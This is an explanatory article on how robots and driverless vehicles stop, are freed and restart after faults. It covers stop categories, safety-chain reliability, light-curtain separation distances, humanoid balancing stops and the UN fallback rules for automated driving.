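# Stranded and trapped robots, and how to stop, free and restart them safely after a fault

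## Faults, safe states and the stages of a stoppage

A robot may stop in the middle of its work because a sensor gives a false reading, a motor overheats, a wheel catches on a kerb or a radio link drops. The stoppage lasts from that interruption until the robot is working again. Safety engineers give stoppages separate attention because a stopped robot can often still move. Its motors may still have power, a raised arm or compressed spring may store energy, and its control software may remember the unfinished task and resume it as soon as the way is clear. People also walk up to a stopped robot, which they seldom do while it is running.

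Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, used Korean injury records to collect 369 accidents between 2009 and 2019 in which robots injured workers. Maintenance accounted for 43% of them, installation or preparation for 11%, and operation for 46%. The typical accidents during operation also involved irregular jobs, such as pulling out a foreign object without stopping the robot properly. In just over half of the 369 cases, the machine caught or crushed part of the worker's body. The figures do not include hours worked, so they give no accident rate for any task. But 43% is a large share for maintenance, because a factory robot normally spends far more time producing than under repair.

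### Faults and failures

A fault is a defect or wrong internal state in hardware, software or sensing that can lead to wrong behaviour. Examples include a cracked wheel bearing and a stored position half a metre from the robot's true position. A failure is the event in which a machine or part loses the ability to do what it should, as when the bearing seizes and the wheel no longer turns.

Engineers disagree about whether a fault or a failure comes first. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines a fault as an "inability to perform as required, due to an internal state" and describes a failure as the event that results in one (*fault*, 2015). *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) uses the opposite order, taken from ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electronic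 safety, in which a fault is an abnormal condition that can cause a failure. Both orders hold, depending on whether the failure is in one part or in the whole robot. If a bearing fails, the wheel drive has a fault, and that fault may later make the whole robot fail to steer. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) warns that the terms have no consistent meaning across standards, so anyone comparing two fault reports should check the definitions first.

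For stoppages, the most useful definition of a fault is the one in IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics. It defines a fault as an abnormal condition that *may* reduce or end a unit's capability, and the OPC Foundation reproduces this definition in its own reference. The word "may" matters because a machine can have a fault for weeks before anything fails. A fault is latent if it is present but neither the machine nor the people responsible for it have detected it, so a robot with a latent fault looks fit to continue.

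### Hazards and safe states

A hazard is "a potential source of injury or damage to health", in the words of the EU's machinery directive, *Directive 2006/42/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006). A heavy arm raised over a workbench is a hazard even when nobody stands under it. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Gracefully*, put a number on this for household robots. They assume that the robot fails at a given moment and add up, over every part or load *r* of the robot and every person or object *e* nearby:

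impact = Σ P(*e* comes to harm from *r* | failure) × S(*e*, *r*)

P is a probability and S is a severity score. Hot coffee has a higher S than iced water, and a bottle carried close to a person has a higher P than one held at arm's length. The formula leaves out how likely the failure is, so it is a poor guide to buying a robot, but it is useful for deciding where and in what posture a robot should come to rest after a fault to do the least damage.

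A safe state is a condition, defined in advance by the designers, in which the machine poses an acceptable risk after a fault. The machine does not have to be at a standstill. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) contrasts a robot vacuum cleaner, which can simply be switched off, with a moving driverless vehicle, which may have to slow down gradually and send warning signals. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots that run on learned software, argues that no response is safe for every machine, because an immediate stop can hurt people when the robot is balancing, bearing a load or in physical contact with someone. The standards therefore define several stop categories, which differ in when the power goes off.

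A related term for driverless vehicles is the minimal risk condition, the stable stopped condition that a vehicle is meant to reach when it cannot continue its trip. Stolte and colleagues found that a draft of ISO 21448, another automotive standard, equates this with a safe state, while the technical report ISO/TR 4804 distinguishes the two. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), a paper on remotely driven vehicles, also distinguishes them. The distinction is useful because the minimal risk condition is whatever stopped condition the vehicle's built-in mechanisms bring it to. If they stop a car in a traffic lane just behind a blind bend, the car has worked as designed, but the risk may still be too high.

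### Trapped machines, stranded machines and entrapped people

A trapped machine is held in place by an obstacle, the terrain or its own jammed parts, but could move if released. An example is a robot arm whose gripper has hooked behind a bent bracket while its motors keep pulling. A stranded machine has stopped and cannot continue without outside help, whether or not anything is broken. A driverless car stopped at the roadside with a failed sensor is stranded, and so is a working car boxed in by roadworks. An entrapped person is someone the machine holds, pins or encloses. *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System* describes a fatal accident in 1984 in which a die-casting operator was entrapped between the rear end of a hydraulic robot and a steel safety bar.

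Stranded machines, trapped machines and entrapped people need different handling. A stranded machine may need only a tow, but a trapped one may leap forward when its rescuer removes the obstacle. If a person is entrapped, the movement that would free the machine may crush them.

Suppose a 40 kg robot delivers medicines in a hospital. It has two driven wheels and two castors, and receives its orders by radio. It cuts a corridor corner too closely and wedges its left driven wheel under the lower edge of a steel door frame. The robot is trapped, because it could roll if the frame were not holding the wheel, and stranded, because it cannot free itself. No part has broken, but the left motor keeps pushing against the frame while the right wheel slips on the polished floor. The software estimates position between landmarks by counting wheel turns, so it places the robot further down the corridor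 than it is. This wrong position estimate is a fault. Until a check detects it, the fault is latent and will remain even after a porter pulls the wheel free.

### From the fault to the restart

The stoppage of the hospital robot, if all goes well, runs through seven stages.

1. A fault occurs. Here the obstacle comes first, and the slipping wheel then corrupts the position estimate.
2. The machine or a person recognises that something is wrong. The left motor draws a high current although its wheel does not turn, or a nurse sees the robot straining at the door.
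3. The machine stops. A monitor triggers a protective stop automatically, or somebody presses the emergency stop.
4. A latch holds the machine stopped. This is logic that keeps the stop in force after its cause has gone, so that the robot does not drive off the instant the wheel comes loose.
5. Someone frees or repairs the machine.
6. Someone resets it. A reset is a deliberate act that clears the latched stop and by itself causes no movement.
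7. The machine restarts, on a separate command that lets it move again.

Real stoppages can skip stages or return to earlier ones. A power cut stops a robot before anybody has recognised a fault, and a technician who repairs one defect may find another. Latent faults are awkward because they can remain uncorrected through all the later stages, as when staff free a wedged wheel but don't correct the robot's position estimate.

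Reaching a safe state completes only the third stage, and the robot may still be unable to do its job. For a set of faults *f*, Stolte and colleagues give a system the value o(*f*) = 1 if it is in a safe state and provides its specified function, 0 if it is in a safe state without providing it, and −1 otherwise. The hospital robot, standing without drive power at the door frame, has the value 0. To return it to 1, somebody must remove faults from *f*, which pressing the reset button does not do. The alternative is to accept a reduced service that the machine can deliver safely with the fault present, as a car engine does in limp-home mode. The scheme assumes that engineers know every combination of faults that can arise, which Stolte and colleagues acknowledge is challenging.

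Task recovery means restoring the conditions needed to continue the interrupted task. The hospital robot needs a wheel that turns freely, a corrected position, and medicines that are still in their compartment and fit for use. Sometimes such recovery is impossible. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that a failure can leave a robot in a state from which it cannot continue its original plan. They also give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The cause isn't clear from the failed grip alone. It may be an outdated position, an unsuitable grip or a late movement, so a robot that merely tries again may repeat the mistake.

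Resumption means carrying on with the task, and even full recovery does not justify it on its own. By the time the hospital robot is fit to drive, the ward may have fetched the medicines by hand, or a cleaner may be kneeling in front of the robot. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* requires both that the original problem is resolved and that authority is renewed, meaning that whoever is entitled to decide has allowed the robot to proceed.

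### Three ways in which harm arises

A known fault in one system may not stop the machines around it. In 1979, a problem with the automated inventory system at a Ford plant in Michigan led Robert Williams, aged 25, to climb a storage rack to fetch parts by hand. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) recounts that the one-ton transfer vehicles were still active, and the arm of one crushed him. Two years later, in Japan, Kenji Urada climbed over a safety fence to repair a robot arm and accidentally set it moving. His colleagues did not know that opening the fence would have cut the power.

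A robot can also keep driving when it should stop, even though none of its components has failed. On 26 October 2026 a Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn against a red light, according to *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in The Machine Record's incident registry. A bus driver braked hard, the bus hit the robot and standing passengers fell. Tallinn Transport said up to nine people were injured, while *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) reports the number as nine. Starship blamed the night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the signals. Car makers treat such limits of perception under a different standard from defects, but in a stoppage both leave the robot in a wrong internal state that sets off no alarm.

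Stopping can itself be dangerous, depending on where the robot stops. In January 2026 a Coco Robotics robot stopped on a rail crossing in Miami after what the company called a rare hardware failure. According to FOX Business' *SEE IT*, a witness told reporters that it had stood there for roughly 15 minutes, and that a delivery driver had called the company, before a passenger train destroyed it. Almost anywhere else, a small robot standing still would have been in a safe state. NDTV's *Food Delivery Robot Stuck On Tracks Demolished By Train In Miami* adds a case from the same month in Phoenix, where a Waymo robotaxi stopped on light-rail tracks and its passenger jumped out. The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks* reports that in November another Waymo car stood on the tracks with the crossing gates down, then reversed through the gate arm to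 get clear. A rule against all movement after a stop would have kept that car on the tracks. The car damaged the barrier, and the registry lists no collision with a train.

How a robot stops matters as much as where it stops. Nguyen and colleagues' simulator models a failed motor driver and an emergency stop with the same setting, which removes all control from a joint. When they apply it to a robot's shoulder, the arm drops onto the table.

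The remaining danger is that the robot restarts while the cause of the stoppage or a person is still there. On 18 June 2016 an assembly line stopped at Ajin USA, a car-parts maker in Alabama, and four workers entered a robot station to clear a sensor fault. The robot restarted abruptly and crushed Regina Allen Elsea, who was 20. The line had stopped and people knew why, but nothing reliable held the robot stopped while they were inside. The U.S. Department of Labor, in *Alabama auto parts supplier to Kia and Hyundai, staffing agencies face $2.5M* (2016), cited the company for letting workers enter without shutting the machine down and for not providing locks to isolate its energy. OSHA, the department's safety agency, later announced that an independent review commission had affirmed citations in the case. Vehicles can also restart too soon. In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi stopped after hitting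 a pedestrian, then moved off with her underneath. The Starship robot in the Tallinn collision also moved again, though the parties dispute the details. Tallinn Transport alleged that it left before the police arrived, while Starship said its data showed that the robot moved to a safe spot beside the road and waited several minutes. On either account, someone or something had judged the way to be clear.

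### Why operators want automatic restart

People leave out the latch and human check that would prevent an accident like the one at Ajin because of availability, the share of time in which a machine can do its work. An idle production line costs money by the minute, and a stranded car blocks a road or a tram line. Somebody also has to go and look at the stopped machine, which is hard when one person minds many machines. David Michaels, then head of OSHA, said the production targets of Ajin's customers, Hyundai and Kia, often forced suppliers' staff to work six and sometimes seven days a week. Lee and colleagues likewise connect the habit of correcting errors without a complete stop with repetitive work and tight deadlines, although they infer this from accident reports and did not measure pressure.

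Suppose a hospital runs 20 of the delivery robots, each stops needlessly five times a day, and a member of staff needs six minutes to walk over, check and restart it. Those 100 stops take ten hours of staff time a day, more than one full-time job, and automatic restart would save nearly all of it. But suppose also that in one stop out of a thousand, somebody's hand or foot is in the way. Because there are 100 stops a day, with automatic restart a robot would start up against a person about once every ten days.

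Needless stops can reduce safety as well as costing money. Each one brings someone within reach of the machine, and a person who clears the same false alarm five times a day will be tempted to leave the power on. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* therefore recommends that testers count unnecessary interruptions separately from justified ones, instead of treating every stop as a safe outcome. Gao and colleagues describe the opposite risk. Fewer human interventions may cut costs, but a robot that does not get help when it needs it can become unsafe.

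The EU Machinery Regulation, in the text on EUR-Lex, allows a machine in automatic mode to restart without intervention only if this does not lead to a hazardous situation. That is hard for the machine to establish. If the sensor on the hospital robot's left wheel registers a quarter turn after the stop, the wheel has come free and the cause of the stoppage is gone. But the reading would be the same if a porter had just worked the wheel loose and still had his fingers between it and the frame.

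## Choosing the safe state and building the stop

Designers choose a safe state for each of a machine's operating conditions, because a posture that is harmless in one place can be dangerous in another. An operating condition combines what the machine is doing, what it carries, where it is and who may be nearby. For each condition, the designer works out what would happen if the power went off, since gravity, springs, compressed air and momentum still act on the machine after its motors lose power. If the outcome is acceptable, switching off is the safe state. If it isn't, the designer can add hardware that makes it acceptable, or choose another state and list the sensors, motors and software that must keep working for the machine to reach it.

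Without power, the 40 kg hospital robot soon rolls to a halt on a level floor. On a five-degree ramp, with nothing to hold its wheels, it would accelerate at about 0.85 m/s² and reach 2.3 m/s, faster than a brisk walk, within three metres. A spring-applied brake prevents this. The spring presses the brake shut, and an electromagnet holds it open only while current flows, so a power cut stops the wheels. With such brakes, the robot is fail-passive on the ramp too: it becomes safe when it loses power. The same kind of brake in the shoulder joint would have kept the arm in Nguyen and colleagues' simulation from dropping onto the table.

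Brakes do not make a robot safe if it has stopped in an unsafe place. If the robot develops a fault in a lift doorway, it should drive a metre clear before it switches off, which requires a working drive and at least one working sensor that detects people and obstacles. If that sensor has failed, it is better to stop in the doorway and sound an alarm. So a designer usually needs a ranked list of safe states for each condition, each relying on less working equipment than the one above it. The table gives the top entry for some typical conditions.

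| Operating condition | If the power goes off at once | Preferred safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot in a level corridor | It rolls to a halt | Power off |
| Delivery robot on a ramp | It rolls downhill unless a brake holds it | Power off, with spring-applied brakes |
| Delivery robot in a lift doorway or on a rail crossing | It blocks the door or the track | Drive clear, then power off |
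| Arm holding a heavy part with an electromagnet | The part falls | Lower the part, then power off |
| Humanoid in mid-step | It falls over | Balanced standstill, or a controlled descent to the floor |
| Driverless car at motorway speed | It coasts through traffic without control | Brake under control, in lane or at the roadside |

### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, classifies stops by what happens to the power supplied to the actuators (the motors and valves that move the machine).

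A category 0 stop cuts this power immediately. The stop signal opens contactors (heavy-duty switches in the supply) or blocks the pulses that the drive electronics send to the motor. The motor can no longer push, and any spring-applied brakes clamp shut. The standard classes this as an uncontrolled stop, because nothing controls the machine's motion while it slows. The joints of a fast robot arm brake at different rates, so the gripper may swing well away from its programmed path. The main advantage of category 0 is that it works however badly the control software has failed.

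In a category 1 stop, the power stays on until the machine has stopped. An arm's drives slow all its joints together, the gripper stays on its path, the brakes clamp, and then the contactors open. This puts less strain on the gears and is often quicker, because the motors help with the braking. But the drive that has to slow the arm may be the part with the fault, so designers add a safety timer or speed monitor that cuts the power if the arm does not slow as it should. Suppose the arm normally stops in 0.4 seconds and the timer allows 0.5. If a faulty drive keeps the arm moving at 2 m/s, the arm can travel another metre before the timer cuts the power.

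A category 2 stop also slows the machine under control, but leaves the power on afterwards. It suits a machine that stops often and briefly, or one that must hold a load in position. The motors can still move the machine, so anyone who reaches into it relies on a monitor, which must check that the machine stays where it stopped and cut the power if it creeps.

IEC 60204-1 permits only category 0 or 1 for an emergency stop, which is usually triggered with a red mushroom-shaped button, so the power must eventually go off. The designer may choose any of the three categories for an automatic protective stop, based on a risk assessment. Safety must depend mainly on the protective stop, because an emergency stop works only if somebody notices the danger, reaches the button and presses it in time. A person whose arm is in the machine may be unable to do that.

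### The safety chain and its reliability

Engineers divide the equipment behind a stop into detection, evaluation and reaction. In a typical factory cell, detection is handled by a light curtain, a row of infrared beams across an opening. When a hand or leg interrupts a beam, the receiver switches off two output signals. A fail-safe controller, an industrial computer that checks itself for errors, evaluates these signals. If either goes off, or if they disagree, it triggers a stop and latches it. Two contactors in series carry out the reaction, and either can disconnect the motors alone.

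Some failures in this chain, such as a dead beam emitter, only stop the machine unnecessarily. A contactor whose contacts have welded together is dangerous, because it leaves the motors connected when somebody steps through the curtain. The usual measure of reliability, PFHD, counts only dangerous failures. It is the average probability per hour of a failure that would prevent the chain from stopping the machine on demand. The whole chain fails if any of its three parts does, so its PFHD is the sum of theirs.

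*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives dangerous failure rates for an emergency-stop reference design published by Siemens. Detection contributes 0.91 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, evaluation 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ and the two contactors 1.45 × 10⁻⁹. The total is about 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one dangerous failure in roughly 15,500 years of continuous running. A company with 10,000 such stops running continuously should expect one about every 19 months.

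ISO 13849-1, the main standard for safety-related controls, converts the probability into a performance level (PL) from a to e. PL a requires less than 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour, b less than 10⁻⁵, c less than 3 × 10⁻⁶, d less than 10⁻⁶ and e less than 10⁻⁷. A parallel standard, IEC 62061, uses safety integrity levels, and its level 3 corresponds to PL e. The Siemens design reaches the top level under both standards, but IEC 62061 gives a total of 12.4 × 10⁻⁹. Nearly all the difference comes from the contactors, whose result is five times worse under IEC 62061 because the calculation assumes that one dangerous failure in ten disables both of them together. Such a large difference for identical hardware shows that a PFHD is accurate to within an order of magnitude at best.

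For a contactor the calculation begins with wear. Manufacturers state a B10D value, the number of switching cycles by which 10% of samples have failed dangerously. The mean time to a dangerous failure, MTTFD, is then

MTTFD = B10D / (0.1 × *n*)

where *n* is the number of cycles per year. A contactor with a B10D of one million that switches 100 times a day has an MTTFD of about 274 years. If needless stops double the switching, the figure halves. Engineers combine this value with three further inputs. One is the architecture, chiefly whether a second channel can still stop the machine when one has failed. Another is diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that the system detects itself, which is at least 99% in the Siemens design because the controller checks that both contactors have opened. The last is resistance to common causes, such as heat that welds both contactors at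 once.

The PFHD covers random hardware failures, but not a light curtain mounted too high or a wrongly chosen safe state. A pair of contactors that reliably cuts power to a walking humanoid would reach PL e, even though the robot would fall over every time the power was cut.

### How far a person walks while the machine is stopping

A perfectly reliable stop can still come too late, because a person who has crossed the light curtain keeps walking while the machine slows down. ISO 13855 sets the minimum distance between the curtain and the hazard. Ding and colleagues use its familiar form:

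S = K × T + C

S is the distance in millimetres, and T is the total time in seconds from the interruption of the beam until the dangerous movement has ended. K is a fixed approach speed, 1,600 mm/s for a walking person and 2,000 mm/s for a reaching hand. C allows for how far a hand or arm can get through the beams before the curtain responds. For a fine-meshed curtain it is 8 × (*d* − 14), where *d* is the diameter in millimetres of the smallest object that the curtain reliably detects. The edition in force, from 2024, writes C as D_DS and adds a term Z for any further allowance the application needs:

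S = K × T + D_DS + Z

Suppose a light curtain with *d* = 30 mm guards a robot arm. The curtain responds in 11 milliseconds, the controller in 49, and the arm needs 240 to stop, so T is 0.3 seconds. D_DS is 8 × 16 = 128 mm, and Z is zero. At hand speed, S is 2,000 × 0.3 + 128 = 728 mm. Because this is more than 500 mm, which is further than a hand alone would cover, the standard allows the designer to recalculate at walking speed, which gives 1,600 × 0.3 + 128 = 608 mm. The curtain must stand at least 61 cm from the nearest point the moving arm can reach.

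The person covers 480 of those 608 mm while the arm is still stopping. Every extra tenth of a second of stopping time adds 160 mm to the distance needed, so a worn brake can make a correctly placed curtain unsafe. The formula also assumes walking pace, so someone who runs or stumbles through the opening will reach the arm sooner.

### When cutting the power is the hazard

All of this assumes the machine becomes harmless when its motors lose power. A hovering drone does not, and neither does a humanoid robot, which has to keep correcting its balance even when standing still. The humanoid's preferred safe state is active, meaning it needs power and working control. A 35 kg humanoid whose centre of mass drops 60 cm in a fall releases about 200 joules, as much as a 10 kg toolbox falling two metres.

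Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a conventional safety chain around a Unitree G1, a small humanoid, to find out how much of the chain still works for such a machine. The robot walks between two stations along a conveyor, in an area of 3 by 1.5 metres, and picks up and drops a one-inch cube. The conveyor encloses most of the area, and a light curtain guards the open side. If a person or the robot breaks the beams, or somebody presses the emergency stop, a fail-safe Siemens controller sends the robot a stop message by radio. The robot should then come to a balanced standstill. A certified safety protocol gives the messages sequence numbers, checksums and a time limit, so the receiver can recognise lost, corrupted or late messages.

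In the cell, a software controller on the robot's own Linux computer takes the place of contactors. It receives the message and commands the walking software to halt. The computer is an ordinary commercial product without a safety rating. The robot can also stop for obstacles that its laser scanner detects, but the researchers left this out of the safety argument because they had not established how reliable it is.

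Their timing budget mixes measured values with figures from a data sheet and settings in the controller:

| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain responds | 11 ms | Specified in the data sheet |
| Safe input module passes the signal on | 4–10 ms | Configured |
| Fail-safe controller completes its cycle | 15–40 ms | Measured |
| Radio delivers the stop message | 30–39 ms | Measured |
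| Time limit for a missing message | up to 192 ms | Configured |
| Robot's computer receives and handles the message | 5–20 ms | Measured |
| Robot comes to a standstill | 0.3–1.0 s | Measured from video |

Ding and colleagues put the worst-case total time at about 1.1 seconds. The robot's own stopping time accounts for nearly nine-tenths of that. The total is consistent with the measured radio delay of 39 ms. If a message is lost and the robot waits out the full time limit, the slowest values add up to 1.27 seconds.

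They publish no separation distance for the cell, but one can be calculated from the formula. With a 30 mm curtain and the longer time, S is 1,600 × 1.27 + 128, or about 2.2 metres. If the robot is also walking towards the opening, at an assumed 0.5 m/s, it would cover up to another 64 cm. That brings the distance to 2.8 metres, almost the full length of the work area. The curtain would have to stand well outside the cell, or the robot would have to stay far from the open side.

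The slowest stop matters so much because a humanoid cannot stop equally fast at every point of its stride. With both feet on the ground it has a broad base and can slow down quickly. With one foot in the air, it usually has to put that foot down in the right place before it can stand still. Researchers call this place the capture point, and in a simple model it lies ahead of the centre of mass by

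*x* = *v* × √(*h* / *g*)

where *v* is the walking speed, *h* the height of the centre of mass and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. For *h* = 0.7 m, a robot walking at 0.4 m/s has its capture point 11 cm ahead, perhaps still within the length of its foot. At 1 m/s the point is 27 cm ahead, and the robot has to take another step. A harder stop can make things worse. Ding and colleagues point out that an abrupt halt may disturb the robot more than its balance controller can correct, so that the protective stop itself causes the fall.

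### Why certification ends at the balancing controller

Established methods can assess everything in the cell up to the point where the stop command leaves the fail-safe controller, although Ding and colleagues have not yet calculated a PFHD for their own hardware. Beyond that point, they have no failure rate for the walking software, no figure for how many of its own faults it would detect, and no safety-rated computer to run it on. The whole chain therefore has no PFHD, and they claim no performance level for it. An open contactor stays open without electricity or software, but a balanced standstill ends as soon as a sensor drops out, a motor reaches its limit or the software crashes.

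In twelve trials, they cut the controller's connection to the robot in four different ways. Each time, the robot reached a stable standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds without toppling. This is some evidence that the robot can stop, but twelve successes are too few to establish reliability. A robot that fell in one stop out of five would have about a 7% chance of passing all twelve trials. A later study is to report the rates of needless stops and a full set of stopping distances.

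The stop category is unsettled too. The paper tentatively compares the balanced halt to category 1, but a category 1 stop ends with the power off. A robot that keeps balancing under power is closer to category 2, which IEC 60204-1 does not permit for an emergency stop. The paper leaves the classification open until someone verifies how the robot stops internally and whether its power ever goes off. This is a practical conflict for humanoid designers, because the emergency stop button has to cut the power the robot needs to stay balanced.

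One response is to predict whether the robot can still stop. Ding and colleagues describe a monitor in which a neural network estimates from the robot's current state whether a fallback controller could still bring it to a balanced standstill. If the estimate falls below a threshold chosen by the designer, the monitor starts the stop while it is still possible. A cautious threshold interrupts the work often, while a lenient one lets the robot enter states where stopping would make it fall.

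Such a monitor could prevent many falls, but it outputs a learned probability, not a guarantee. Suppose a humanoid stops ten times in 24 hours and the monitor is wrong once in a thousand stops. That makes about 4 × 10⁻⁴ bad stops per hour, which is worse than PL a allows. To get below the limit for PL d, the monitor could be wrong at most once in about 417,000 stops. The comparison is rough, since a PFHD describes hardware failures and not mistaken predictions, but it suggests how much evidence a certifier would want.

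A humanoid can also avoid balancing indefinitely by kneeling, squatting or folding down onto a broad base and then switching off. The whole movement then qualifies as a category 1 stop. If the controller fails halfway down, the robot has less far to fall. But the robot has to work properly during the descent, it needs free floor space, and its folding knees and hips can pinch someone standing close by. The descent also takes longer than a balanced halt. If kneeling adds two seconds and the robot counts as hazardous until it is down, the separation distance grows by 3.2 metres. A designer could use both methods, with a quick balanced halt for someone at the light curtain and a slow descent if the robot has to stay stopped. Research on softening falls is useful as a last resort, though much of it aims to protect the robot and not the person underneath.

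No dedicated standard for industrial humanoids existed when Ding and colleagues wrote in August 2026. ISO is drafting one, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots whose stability depends on active control. Until ISO publishes it, manufacturers have to borrow from standards for fixed arms and wheeled vehicles, which assume that a machine without power is safe.

### Minimal risk conditions for driverless vehicles

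A driverless car will not topple when it stops, but traffic keeps moving around it. The term for its stopped condition, "minimal risk condition", comes from SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation. According to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), the term covers both where the car stops and how it behaves once stopped, and it also applies when the car could continue a trip but should not. A level 4 or 5 car needs no human driver as a backup, so its automated system must reach this condition itself.

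The term "minimal risk condition" overstates what a car can achieve. In January 2020 the British Standards Institution (BSI) defined it as a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised". BSI's revised definition of June 2020, in *Minimal risk condition* (2020), describes a stable, stopped condition that serves to reduce the risk of a crash. The newer wording is more realistic because a car with a failed steering motor may have no good place to stop within reach, but it can still reduce the risk by braking.

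ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024) classifies the ways of reaching the safe state and sets minimum requirements for the two simplest. In a straight stop, the car brakes without steering to follow the lane. In an in-lane stop, it keeps to its lane while braking. Both require little of a damaged vehicle and take only seconds. At a deceleration of 4 m/s², a car travelling at 100 km/h stops in 7 seconds and 96 metres.

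A car that stops in its lane risks being hit from behind. A driver approaching at 130 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² travels 163 metres before stopping. If a bend limits the driver's view of the stopped car to 100 metres, the driver will hit it or have to swerve. At 50 km/h on a city street, the same driver needs only 37 metres, but the stopped car may still block an ambulance, and its passengers may get out into moving traffic.

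Pulling over avoids most of these problems but requires far more of a vehicle that already has a fault. The car has to detect cyclists beside it and faster cars behind, steer across one or more lanes, and recognise whether the roadside is firm and free of people. It may need half a minute or longer to find a suitable place. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi moved off with a pedestrian underneath because it was trying to pull out of the traffic. The manoeuvre was meant to reduce the risk, but the car had not detected where she was.

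The better choice depends partly on how long the car will have to stand there. Let *q* be the added probability of a collision during the pull-over, and let *a* and *b* be the probabilities per minute that another vehicle hits the stopped car in the lane and at the roadside. Pulling over is safer if the car will stand for longer than

*t* = *q* / (*a* − *b*)

If *q* is 1 in 10,000, *a* is 1 in 20,000 and *b* is 1 in 200,000, the break-even point is about 2.2 minutes. These numbers are invented, and the formula treats all collisions as equally severe, but the example shows why stopping in lane can be right for a car that recovers within seconds and wrong for one that has to wait half an hour for a tow truck. If a sensor fault makes the lane change ten times as risky, the break-even point rises to 22 minutes.

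### The fallback duties in the UN rules

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted common rules for automated driving, Regulation No. 185, at its session of 22 to 26 June 2026. They are not yet in force. Under a notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, the regulation will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, unless more than one-fifth of the participating states and organisations object within six months. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said in March that the draft relied more on manufacturers' safety management, their documented safety argument and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. His account appears in the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, a page on a website that tracks and summarises such documents.

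The regulation takes the same approach to fallback duties. It specifies when a vehicle must enter a "mitigated risk condition", but not which manoeuvre to use or where to stop. Draft guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, adds that the vehicle should finish fully stopped with its parking brake on, possibly with its hazard lights flashing. The acceptable outcomes it lists are stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the motorway and driving to the nearest parking space. The manufacturer therefore chooses between lane and roadside, and has to defend that choice in the safety argument.

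A British paper of September 2026 lists several reasons for entering the condition: a collision, a fault, a remote shutdown order, a situation the system wasn't designed for, or a user's failure to take over. It also leaves open how to define the condition and assess its risk, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

An explicit duty for failed handovers, for example, is still missing. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council want to add one that applies when a user has had time to take over but is not suitably engaged. The system would have to end the handover, tell the user why, and bring the vehicle to a mitigated risk condition. If the user had asked for the handover, the system could keep driving instead. They would also require the system to go straight to the fallback when too little time remains for a handover. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of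 the paper, preparatory talks among the drafting group's experts in April led to a recommendation to leave out an explanation of fallback, because the group had not fully explored how fallback differs between its two classes of automated driving feature.

Manufacturers must report cases in which a vehicle fails to achieve a mitigated risk condition when it needs one. In a drafting paper of 26 April 2026, SAE, the engineering body behind J3016, noted that the text requires no report when the vehicle achieves the condition but stops in an unsafe place, or when it conflicts with other road users on the way there. The regulation does not define an unsafe stopping place, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

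On SAE's reading, a car that develops a fault and parks across a tram line has met its fallback duty, and this item of the reporting rules does not cover it. A collision could trigger a report under another heading, and so might a pattern of bad stops if the manufacturer judged that it posed an unreasonable risk. But a single near miss, in which the passengers get out and the tram brakes in time, could go unrecorded. Regulators could learn from such cases whether manufacturers choose well between stopping in the lane and at the roadside. The British paper of September says the next round of drafting should settle reporting after such a stop, among other matters.

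## Recognising that the machine is stuck, damaged or holding a person

A machine usually detects a problem by comparing the movement its control software predicts with the movement its sensors measure. Engineers call the difference the residual. A large residual means that something is wrong, but it doesn't identify the cause. Detecting a problem is therefore easier than diagnosing it, and a machine that detects a problem but misdiagnoses it can still injure someone.

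### The residual test

For a driven wheel, the residual at time *t* is

*r*(*t*) = | *v*_cmd(*t*) − *v*_meas(*t*) |

where *v*_cmd is the commanded speed and *v*_meas the speed that a sensor on the wheel measures. A monitor raises the alarm at time *t* if

*r*(*s*) > θ for every moment *s* from *t* − *T* to *t*

Here θ is the threshold and *T* the persistence time, which keeps a brief jolt from stopping the machine.

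Suppose the hospital robot's software commands 0.8 m/s when the left wheel wedges under the door frame, and the monitor uses θ = 0.2 m/s and *T* = 0.5 seconds. The left wheel stands still, so its residual is 0.8 m/s and the alarm comes half a second later. The right wheel spins at the commanded speed but slips on the polished floor. Its residual is zero, so it passes the test although it isn't moving the robot.

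To detect slip, the robot needs a measurement that does not depend on its wheels. A gyroscope, which measures rotation, is enough here. If the wheels are 40 cm apart and one is still while the other runs at 0.8 m/s, the robot should be turning at 0.8 / 0.4 = 2 radians per second, or about 115 degrees per second. The gyroscope measures no rotation, so at least one wheel must be slipping or one sensor must be wrong.

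### False alarms and late detection

The jammed wheel is an easy case because its residual is four times the threshold. But if the robot hooks the tube of a patient's drip and slows from 0.8 to 0.5 m/s, the residual is 0.3 m/s, only just above the threshold, and the robot keeps pulling on the tube for the whole persistence time.

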